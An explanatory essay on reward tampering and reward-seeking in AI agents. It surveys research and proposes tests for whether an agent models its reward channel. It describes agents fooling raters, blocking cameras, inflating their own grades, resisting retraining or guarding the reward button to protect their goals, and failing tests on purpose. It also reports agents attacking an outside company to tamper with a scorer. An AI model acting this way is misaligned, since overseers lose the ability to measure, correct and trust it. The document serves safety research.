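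- The other plans as if it would choose every later action by today's function. It sees no reason to avoid or seek the correction, and once it has passed the user it gathers diamonds.

Only the first kind of agent needs a model of how the reward function shapes its own behaviour. The second kind is easier to correct because it ignores that influence when it plans. Hibbard had similarly proved that an agent will not replace its utility function if it judges changes by its present one. He assumed that the environment cannot access the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so.

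Everitt and colleagues' results also require, among other conditions, that the reward function be private to the agent, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might edit it to convince them that it would cooperate.

### When the picture is false

Judging the future by the present rule does not help if the rule is given false information. The rating program scores a camera picture, so taping a picture of a clean floor to the lens would fool the present program as well as any later one. The table gives the expected score for one minute under three ways of scoring. The success rates are invented, and the robot sweeps only in the first row.

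| Plan | Reward received | Present rule applied to the predicted picture | Present rule applied to the believed state of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Change the rating program | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a 1 into the file | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

All three robots can make identical predictions about the lens, the program and the file. The first writes to the file, the second tapes the lens and the third sweeps.

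Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to deal with false inputs. One is to use a reward rule based on the whole history of actions and observations, so that an action such as taping the lens counts against the robot. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable rule always exists, because it can give reward only for following that policy. But designers who could write down the policy would usually find it easier to program it directly.

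The other way, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard, is to have the rule score the agent's beliefs, as in the right-hand column. The earlier worry was that this would give the agent a reason to change its beliefs. To prevent that, Everitt and colleagues have the agent judge future events with its present predictive model as well as its present rule. They also warn that retraining the model can change what its internal numbers mean. Suppose the robot stores a 90% belief in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, the same belief might be stored as (0.1, 0.9), and a rule that still used the first number would reward believing the floor is dirty. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist retraining, while one that plans as if its present model will last does not.

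The remaining difficulty is writing a rule that reads the beliefs correctly. If the rule misreads some of them, the robot can score well by reaching those beliefs, without tampering. The robot's history must also contain enough evidence about the floor for the beliefs to be accurate.

### Learning the goal without steering the answer

Designers rarely know how to write the right rule in full, so Dewey suggested that the agent should learn it. *Value learners & wireheading* describes his proposal, in which the agent assigns probabilities to several utility functions. It scores each possible future by those functions, weighting each one by the probability the agent would give it if that future came about.

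Suppose the office manager wants either clean floors or quiet, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. If the manager wants quiet, standing still satisfies that fully and is worth 1. If the manager wants clean floors, sweeping is worth 0.9 and standing still is worth 0.

- If the robot asks the manager and acts on the answer, it expects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95.
- If it plays itself a forged recording of the manager asking for quiet, and its learning rule accepts recordings at face value, it expects 1.
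- If its learning rule gives no weight to a recording the robot forged, the probabilities stay at 0.5. Standing still is then worth only 0.5, so the robot asks the manager.

A value learner can therefore interfere with the evidence about its goal, much as a reward-seeker can interfere with its reward. A learning process prevents this if its expected result does not depend on the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. In one version, the agent treats what people do and say as evidence about a fixed intended reward function. Designers have to specify how that evidence arises, and their specification may be wrong for evidence the agent has tampered with. In another, the agent estimates what reward function people would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Both versions still give the agent a reason to seek more information, and Everitt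 and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

Even an agent that correctly learns its goal from people may try to change the people. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that serves human preferences could hand out the drug to make its job easier.

### An agent that models its own calculations

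Hibbard addressed this last problem in 2015 with an agent that models part of itself. For each past step, the agent calculates how much value followed. It records those values alongside its observations and looks for the most probable program that explains both. It uses that program to predict the value that will follow each possible next action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan further ahead, so it needs no assumption about what kind of agent it will be later.

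Hibbard wanted an agent with limited computing power to be able to judge improvements to itself. Such an agent can't simulate what it would compute with better hardware, but it can learn a pattern that predicts how well it would do. In his chess example, a program's rating rises with its search depth regularly enough to predict how a stronger program will do before anyone builds it. In an email to Benja Fallenstein, Hibbard (2015) added that the learned function can cover every part of the agent's definition, including how its model and utility function will change.

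In Hibbard's design, the agent simulates people in its model, and its utility comes from their judgments of events. If the people at each step judge what followed that step, the agent keeps up with changing human values but gains by making people easier to please. If one fixed set of people judges everything, that gain disappears, but the agent's definition also requires it to update the set from time to time. An agent acting on the fixed set's judgments might remove that requirement from its definition.

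Hibbard's solution is to compare two judgements of the same events:

$$\delta(n) = \text{value according to people at step } n \;-\; \text{value according to people just before the action}$$

A positive δ means the events look better because people have changed since the action. If the changes fail a chosen condition, the agent records a value of 0 for the action. Otherwise it records the value as judged by people as they were just before the action. Hibbard offers three conditions, which the table applies to invented changes over three minutes.

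| Action | δ after 1, 2 and 3 minutes | No δ is positive | The sum is not positive | The sum is not positive when later minutes count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0, 0, 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Threaten the rater until a dirty floor seems fine | +0.7, +0.7, +0.7 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Play music that irritates the rater, then cheers him up | −0.2, 0, +0.1 | Fails | Passes (−0.1) | Fails (+0.1) |

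In the last column, the three changes have weights 1, 2 and 3. For the music, the weighted sum is −0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = +0.1.

The condition that records a 0 for threats protects the rater, which the self-model alone would not do. Without that condition, the same agent would have learned that high values follow threats, and would have had a reason to make them. The protection works only if the agent's program generalises from past actions to new ones. A robot that has recorded 0 for threats may not expect a 0 for bribes. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the model would prevent such actions, but thought it might be possible to estimate the probability that it would.

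### Trained agents and the pursuit of reward

In all these designs, somebody writes down what the agent scores, but nobody does this for a neural network that learns by trial and error. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that even a very capable network trained on reward need not pursue it.

He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such a person would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. In the office example, the choice is between a dirty floor with a reward of 1 and a clean floor with a reward of 0. A robot that reliably chooses the clean floor is not a reward optimizer, even if it knows everything about the file. An agent can also meet the definition by habit, without representing reward at all.

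Turner's argument rests on what reward does during training. Suppose a robot sweeps with probability 0.6 and idles with probability 0.4. It sweeps and receives a reward of 1, which is above its recent average of 0.5, so a simple training rule raises the probability of sweeping, for example to 0.69. The rule uses the reward to change the robot, but the robot doesn't necessarily use the reward to pick its next action. If the robot never tapes over the camera lens during training, the rule never reinforces taping, whatever the robot might know about cameras.

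In a 2023 note, Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the agent's choices directly and don't have it plan with a model of the world. The limit matters because planning agents such as AIXI maximise reward by construction. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern, a writer on AI, thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show for which algorithms this is true.

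Another critic calls the class Turner describes narrow and largely obsolete. He says language models do optimize reward, and cites cases of reward hacking, or getting a high score by an unintended route, by Anthropic's model Claude. That evidence is ambiguous, because training can reinforce such a trick even if the model has no beliefs about reward, as with the self-graded summaries. A model that reliably repeated the trick at the expense of the task could still count as a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

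Cohen answered the objection while defending his assumption that an advanced agent models the origin of its reward. He agreed that a chess program could be superhuman at collecting reward by trying only to win at chess. But he argued that in tasks like the series of unfamiliar video games, an agent has to optimise reward deliberately to do well, and that an agent that has learned this strategy would find it effective elsewhere too.

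A commenter objected that an agent might chase high scores for other reasons, such as competitiveness. Cohen replied that the reason doesn't matter. If the agent updates its idea of success according to the rewards it sees and then pursues success, it is optimising reward. He compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would go to jail if he tried to enter the White House, which one can do without knowing why he tried.

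The reply works when the agent takes success to be whatever earns reward, but it is weaker when the agent treats reward as fallible evidence of something it can check for itself. Suppose two robots each see a dirty floor, a photograph taped over the camera lens and a reward of 1. One concludes that photographs count as success and tapes another over the lens. The other concludes that the photograph fooled the rater and goes on sweeping. Both have learned how covering the lens affects the reward, so a judge can't tell them apart by testing that knowledge.

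*Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent works towards from the measure of success that shapes its learning. After training ends, an agent only acts on the goals it has acquired. If it keeps learning, as people do, rewards can go on changing those goals while it pursues them.

### Taking the button to protect a goal

An agent that keeps learning may want control of its reward even if it has no interest in reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who expected that an AI would probably want to control the reward button to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Pope called this "convergent powerseeking, not reward seeking". Convergent here means that agents with many different goals would have the same reason to seek this control.

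Suppose a robot's goal is a clean floor. It has 100 minutes left and keeps the floor clean in 90% of the minutes in which it sweeps. The rater, tired of the noise, now presses the reward button only when the robot pauses, and then only half the time. After 10 minutes of this, training will make the robot always pause. The robot could spend 5 minutes taking the button away from the rater. The table shows what each robot expects by its own standard, with a reward-seeking robot for comparison.

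| Robot's goal | Does it believe that rewards change its later behaviour? | Leaves the button | Takes the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | No | 90 | 85.5 |
| Clean floor | Yes | 9 | 85.5 |
| Reward | Either | 50 | 95 |

The robot in the first row assumes it will go on sweeping, so taking the button only wastes 5 minutes. The robot in the second row has the same goal and the same beliefs about the rater and the button, but it predicts that the presses will stop it from sweeping. This belief about its own learning changes its choice. The reward-seeker only needs to believe that pressing the button brings reward.

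The difference also appears in the causal diagrams. For the reward-seeker, the path runs from taking the button to the reward. For the robot that wants a clean floor, it runs from taking the button through the robot's later program and later actions to the floor. Everitt and colleagues find the same kind of path, through the agent's own later decisions, for agents that try to preserve their reward function.

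A robot might need only a cruder belief. If the floor had become dirtier each time the rater rewarded pauses, the robot could learn to keep the rater away from the button without understanding its own learning rule. It would still be relying on how rewards affect its behaviour, even if it recorded that effect only as a fact about floors. So finding that an agent doesn't know how rewards change it is some evidence that it lacks Pope's motive, but no evidence that it lacks the reward-seeker's.

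The two kinds of robot would also treat the button differently. The reward-seeker presses it every minute. The robot that wants a clean floor has no use for the reward itself, and might hide the button in a cupboard. Its rewards would then all be zero, and a training rule that compares each reward with the recent average would soon stop changing the robot.

The same self-knowledge can lead an agent to refuse a reward. In the discussion with Cohen, a commenter described a monk who suspects that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but declines them because he expects that taking them would turn his goals towards the drug. A robot that wants a clean floor and knows its learning rule might avoid taping over the lens for a similar reason. The high reward after the first taping would make it more likely to tape again, and a robot that had learned to tape would leave the floor dirty.

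## Testing a running system for knowledge of its reward channel

An engineer who finds that a robot has taped a photograph over the rater's lens can't tell from this what the robot believed. It may have had a channel model and predicted that the picture would bring a reward, or it may only have had a habit. Perhaps its arm once swung a sheet of paper up against the lens during training, a reward followed, and the training rule made that swing more likely. Such a habit involves no prediction about lenses or rewards. The photograph is even weaker evidence about a self-model, since the robot could have taped it up with or without one.

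Changing the office can distinguish these explanations. A robot with only a habit repeats the old movement, while one with a channel model adjusts to where the lens is now and whether it still affects the reward. The earliest experiments on reward interference mostly left the setting unchanged, so they show that agents interfere but are weak evidence of what the agents knew.

### A tile and a pair of blocks

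*AIXIjs*, the simulator Majha and colleagues used for their blue-square experiments, already included a demonstration of wireheading. In the demonstration, an agent that plans six steps ahead searches for a dispenser, a tile that gives out reward. Another tile affects the reward signal in the same way as the blue square. Once this second tile is within six steps, the agent abandons its search and goes straight there. After that it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same enormous reward.

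Habit cannot explain why the agent turned towards the tile, because it had never stepped on it. Its model of the maze must already have included what the tile would do. The turn at six steps also fits a planner, which should turn at four steps if its horizon is four. But nothing in the maze could have taught the agent the tile's effect beforehand, so the demonstration shows what an agent does with a model of its reward channel, not how it might acquire one.

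In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulator in which the agent has to learn from experience how its reward reaches it. The agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world without the usual reward channel. A program standing in for the human supervisor writes each reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads the reward from that distance. The blocks are ordinary objects that the agent can push, carry or throw.

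The two blocks behave differently. Suppose the base block is at 2 and the supervisor writes a reward of 1 by putting the offset block at 3.

- If the agent drags the offset block to 9, it reads a reward of 7. The supervisor puts the block back when it writes the next reward, so the gain lasts one step.
- If the agent drags the base block to −4, the supervisor still places the offset block relative to the base's old position. A reward of 1 now reads as 3 − (−4) = 7, at this step and every later one.

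In the test task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode. Kumar and colleagues describe three agents that learned from different kinds of feedback, and all of the feedback passed through blocks like these.

| Agent | What the blocks carried | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | The latest reward | Went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples |
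| Imitator | The action a skilled demonstrator would take | Collected apples and left the blocks alone |
| Advice follower | A value for each action, which it maximised one step at a time | Collected apples, but picked up the blocks whenever it came right next to them |

None of these agents needed to know anything about its own program, because the blocks were in the room with it. What they knew about the blocks is less clear. The advice follower may have believed that moving a block raises the feedback, but its behaviour could equally be a simple habit of lifting nearby blocks. One test would be to start an episode with the blocks somewhere new, such as behind the locked door, and see whether the reward learner goes to unlock it.

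Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep it working. They can measure the difference between the value the supervisor wrote and the value the agent read, and they recommend comparing it with the same difference for a baseline agent. The engineer in the office has the same problem. If a robot that isn't trying to affect the cameras knocks one askew with its mop handle in 3 minutes out of 100, she should expect about that many accidents from the robot she is testing.

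### A camera that ends the episode

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox to study a training method. An agent and two boxes start at random places on a grid, which is four squares by four in most runs. The agent should push one box into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera in the bottom right corner points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the episode continues after a box goes in, so the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

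The agent receives 1 for every box and loses 0.01 for every step, for at most 50 steps. The designers keep a second score, the ideal reward, which the agent never sees. It gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each one after that. In an invented example where the honest job with one box takes 8 steps and the trick with both takes 20, the agent receives 0.92 for the honest job and 1.80 for the trick. The ideal reward, before step penalties, is 1 for the honest job and 0 for the trick.

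The agent would receive a reward of 1 for a box even without the camera, because the reward is not computed from the camera's images. Blocking the view only gives the agent time to collect a second reward, which the reward rule should never have offered. Farquhar and colleagues class this as tampering with the reward mechanism, but it is closer to keeping an inspector out than to showing a rater a false image. To plan it, an agent has to know what ends its run of rewards. That knowledge belongs at level 4 of the earlier scale and still requires no model of the agent's own program.

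Farquhar and colleagues first computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration, which works backwards from a complete description of what each action leads to. They varied how many steps of reward the agent considered, from 1 to 50. Their method, MONA, considers one step and adds a rating of how promising each action looks, calculated from a policy that pushes in a single box. With this rating, the one-step agent did the intended job, and agents with long horizons blocked the camera. Without it, agents needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, blocking the view could take up to three boxes, and the more it took, the further ahead an agent could plan without blocking the camera.

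Observing that an agent never interferes with its reward doesn't show that it lacks information about how to do so. The one-step and fifty-step agents were computed from the same description of the grid, including what happens when a box blocks the camera. One of them never blocks it, even though its program contains information about blocking.

Ten neural networks also learned by trial and error under each method. Ordinary training produced networks that blocked the camera, and MONA produced networks that did the job properly. Another experiment started with a network that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behaviour about as fast as it teaches the job from scratch. The experiment does not show whether the network still represented what blocking the camera would do.

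### When the agent is its own rater

In the self-grading experiment described earlier, the agent and the rater are the same language model, which makes it look like the case where self-knowledge should matter most. Africa and Ting give a formal condition under which interfering is the best policy. It has three parts:

1. Some action always brings an expected observed reward of 1, the maximum.
2. Every task-focused action brings an expected reward of at most *r*, which is below 1.
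3. The first action is available in every state.

Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. An agent that always takes the first action collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does the task once and then acts as well as possible collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), the difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0$$

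If honest work brings a reward of at most 0.8, interfering is better by at least 0.2 at every step, however patient the agent is. All three parts describe what the agent's actions do, not what it believes about itself or anything else. The office robot fails the first part because its photograph sometimes falls off the lens, and a robot that has run out of tape fails the third. The proof concerns the best policy, which a learning agent may not find.

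For a model that grades itself, writing the grade 1 meets all three parts if its honest work is imperfect. The experiments also had a third condition, a control in which the model gave no grade and an external measure set the reward. On summaries, Llama's accuracy was about 0.20 in the control and about 0.05 when its own grade was the reward. Mistral, however, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while it inflated its grades. Inflation was also much smaller on movie reviews (about 0.20) than on summaries (0.92), where it is less clear what counts as a good answer.

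Inflating one's own grade requires no self-knowledge. To plan it, the model would need to believe that a grade of 1 brings a reward of 1, much like the office robot's belief about the score file. It need not know that the rater and the writer are one network, since the same belief would be enough if a clerk typed in whatever grade the model dictated. Honest grading requires more knowledge, because to give a poor summary 0.2 the model has to recognise that the summary is poor. To do this reliably over many answers, it needs a fair idea of how often it gets things right.

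The network may not even need the belief about grades, because training can also make giving high grades a habit. To test whether a network that already inflates its grades has only a habit or a model of its reward channel, one would cut the connection between its grades and its reward, then tell the network that it had been cut. A network with only a habit would keep writing a grade of 1.

Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades, even when the grade doesn't affect reward, to influence people's trust, deployment decisions or the choice of future training data. The first two motives require a model of how people use grades. The third comes closer to requiring a self-model, because the AI must expect the training data to change its own behavior.

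### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

A capable model that is told its reward has changed may not believe it, or may recognise that it is being tested. To avoid this problem, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents that describe what an automated grader rewards. These included memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply imitate behaviour it has read about.

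The first attempts changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, and failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. So the researchers gave two parties opposing preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy then uses double marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

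The paper checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the leadership and one users. The method correctly identified the models that pleased the grader and the leadership. But on three of four sets of tasks, it placed the model that pleased users slightly closer to the grader than to users, which the paper attributes to that model's weak training.

Højmark and colleagues tested the honesty of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

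| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same documents changed the late version's behaviour far more. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar numbers in both columns. The comparison is necessary because both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many pages about promises made honesty more prominent in general.

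They also used the method on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. A model can learn a narrow trick, such as marking hard tests to be skipped, without any wider tendency to follow its grader. In a choice of coding style unrelated to cheating, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. At least in gpt-oss-120b, then, the cheating went along with a wider tendency to follow the grader.

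The measure depends on both knowledge and motive, so a model that knows exactly what its grader wants but prefers to serve the user shows no shift towards the grader. The measure can also fail when a model reasons that it is being tested. In some transcripts, models that did so sided with users because they thought graders would reward that. These models were using knowledge of their reward channel, yet they scored as if they had none.

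A quicker test is to read what the system writes about its scorer. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it.

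However, a model's silence about its grader is only weak evidence that it is unaware of it. In tests that Højmark and colleagues built to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's work on the internal activity of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is strong evidence that it had a channel model, because the intervention acted on the belief itself.

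### Four tests for the robot

The engineer can make changes of this sort directly. She needs a copy of the office where a taped lens does no harm, and a record of how often the robot touches cameras by accident. Switching off the robot's learning during the tests also helps, since otherwise a test may teach it what she is testing for.

The table compares three robots in four tests. The first has a habit of taping over the camera. The second has a model of its reward channel and wants reward. The third knows its own processor and learning rule but doesn't know that a camera affects its reward.

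| Test | Habit | Channel model | Self-model without a channel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the camera to a shelf | Reaches for the old spot | Covers the lens on the shelf | Ignores the camera |
| Unplug the camera while the robot watches | Goes on taping | Stops | Ignores the camera |
| Swap the cables so that another camera feeds this robot | Tapes the old camera | Tapes the old one until the rewards point to the other | Ignores both |
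| Ask what reward will follow, before it acts | Guesses in situations it has not tried | Predicts correctly in those situations too | Cannot predict the effect of a covered lens, but can predict how rewards will change its later choices |

In the first three rows, the third robot looks like one that knows nothing. A robot with both a channel model and a self-model would behave like the second robot. So unless the engineer adds to these tests, they can detect a channel model but can't show whether the robot has a self-model.

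#### Moving the link

A single success with the moved camera proves little. If the shelf holds five objects of the same size, a robot that reaches blindly will cover the lens one time in five. If the test is repeated at three new positions, with five objects at each, the robot has less than a 1% chance of covering the lens at all three by luck.

A habit can also be broader than a single movement. If the robot trained in many rooms with cameras in different places, it may have learned to hold paper up to anything round and shiny. It would then pass the test without predicting any reward. The test is more informative if it includes a change that no training room contained, such as a camera that films the floor through a mirror. A robot that understands how the picture affects its reward could cover the mirror.

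The engineer can also make the opposite error and wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't know about its reward channel. The robot may not have noticed that the camera moved, or its arm may not reach the shelf. The engineer can check by offering it an ordinary reward for putting a sticker next to the lens.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) contains a similar test for language models, in which a user claims to be a grader on the model's training run who marks down cautious answers. One variant rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, and another changes the grader's name. A model that acts on the belief that it is being graded should still react to these variants, while one that has only learned to react to a phrase or a name should stop when that phrase or name changes.

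#### Disconnecting it

In another of those prompts, the grader adds that he is off duty and that the conversation isn't being scored. This removes the link between the answer and the score and changes nothing else. If a model was acting for the score and believes him, it should change its answer.

The robot can also learn from its rewards that the link has been cut. Suppose a taped photograph used to bring a reward in 98 minutes out of 100, and the robot starts by giving a 1% chance that someone has cut the link. A reward of 0 is 50 times as likely if the link is cut, so the odds of a cut are about 1 to 2 after one 0 and about 25 to 1 after a second. A robot with a channel model should therefore stop within two or three minutes, whereas a habit that starts at 95% and weakens by a tenth after each failure takes seven failures to fall below one half.

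The difference in speed is suggestive, but a training rule that learns faster would close the gap. Unplugging the camera while the robot watches is a better test, because a robot that knows its reward depends on the camera then has a reason to stop taping before it misses any reward. A robot that keeps taping may not know what a cable does, so the engineer should check whether it expects an unplugged lamp to light.

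A small change lets this test reveal a self-model. The robot in the earlier example, which wanted a clean floor, kept the rater away from the button because it knew that rewards would change its later behaviour. The engineer can leave the button and the rewards working as before, but switch off the training rule and show the robot that she has done so. A robot that was protecting its goal then has no reason to guard the button, while a robot that wants reward keeps pressing it. A robot that has only noticed that floors get dirtier after certain presses will probably keep guarding the button, at least until it sees that the floors stay clean. The test fails if the robot expects her to switch training back on later.

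#### Swapping channels

This test is for locating knowledge, which here means knowing which camera supplies the robot's reward. The robot in the earlier two-camera example ended with odds of 729 to 1 in favour of camera 1. If the engineer then swaps the cables, each disagreement divides those odds by 9, so the robot is at even odds after three disagreements and favours camera 2 by 729 to 1 after six. A robot that had considered a possible swap would come to favour camera 2 sooner. So the engineer should not conclude from the first few minutes that a robot lacks a channel model, since even a robot with a good one needs time to update. A robot can also get its reward without locating knowledge by covering both cameras.

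To test for a self-model as well, she can put up a notice saying that camera 2 now feeds the robot whose processor has the number 7731. A robot that knows its processor's number can switch cameras at once, while the notice helps other robots no more than the wiring plan did. She can't write "your reward now comes from camera 2", because that would give away the answer. Passing the test takes very little self-knowledge, since a robot could have read the number off its own casing and know nothing else about the processor.

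#### Asking for predictions

Asking the robot to predict what will happen tests what it knows separately from what it wants. A robot that would never tape a lens may still predict correctly that taping brings a reward. The best questions concern situations it has never met. For example, it could be asked what reward follows if the floor is clean and a dust cloth covers the lens. A robot that models the picture will answer 0, while one that has only learned that covered lenses go with rewards will answer 1. With ten yes-or-no questions of this kind, a robot that guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of getting them all right.

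If the robot cannot answer questions, the engineer may be able to read its predictions from its planner. If it contains a language model, she can ask it, but a right answer may come from general reading about cameras and have no effect on the robot's choices. In Højmark and colleagues' early experiments, for example, models could state a newly learned belief when asked but often did not mention it while doing a task. So after a correct prediction shows that the robot has the knowledge, the engineer still needs one of the other tests to show that the robot uses it.

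A question about the reward channel can also teach the robot about it. The engineer should question one copy of the robot and watch another, and mix in questions about lamps, doors and other things that have no effect on reward.

The most direct way to look for a self-model is to ask the robot about its own future behaviour. A tester might ask how often it will pause if the rater rewards pauses for a week, then run the week and compare the result with its answer. But the robot could answer well from a record of its past behaviour, as an outside observer could. To rule this out, the tester can give the same record to a second system and see whether the robot predicts its own behaviour better than the second system does.

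All four tests work only if the robot isn't trying to fail them. If it has learned that engineers lock away whatever it shows an interest in, it has a reason to reach for the camera's old spot on the ceiling or give a wrong prediction. Failing on purpose also requires knowledge of the engineers but not of its own program. An engineer can make deliberate failure harder by running the tests as ordinary maintenance, moving cameras when someone repaints a wall and changing cables when an electrician is due.
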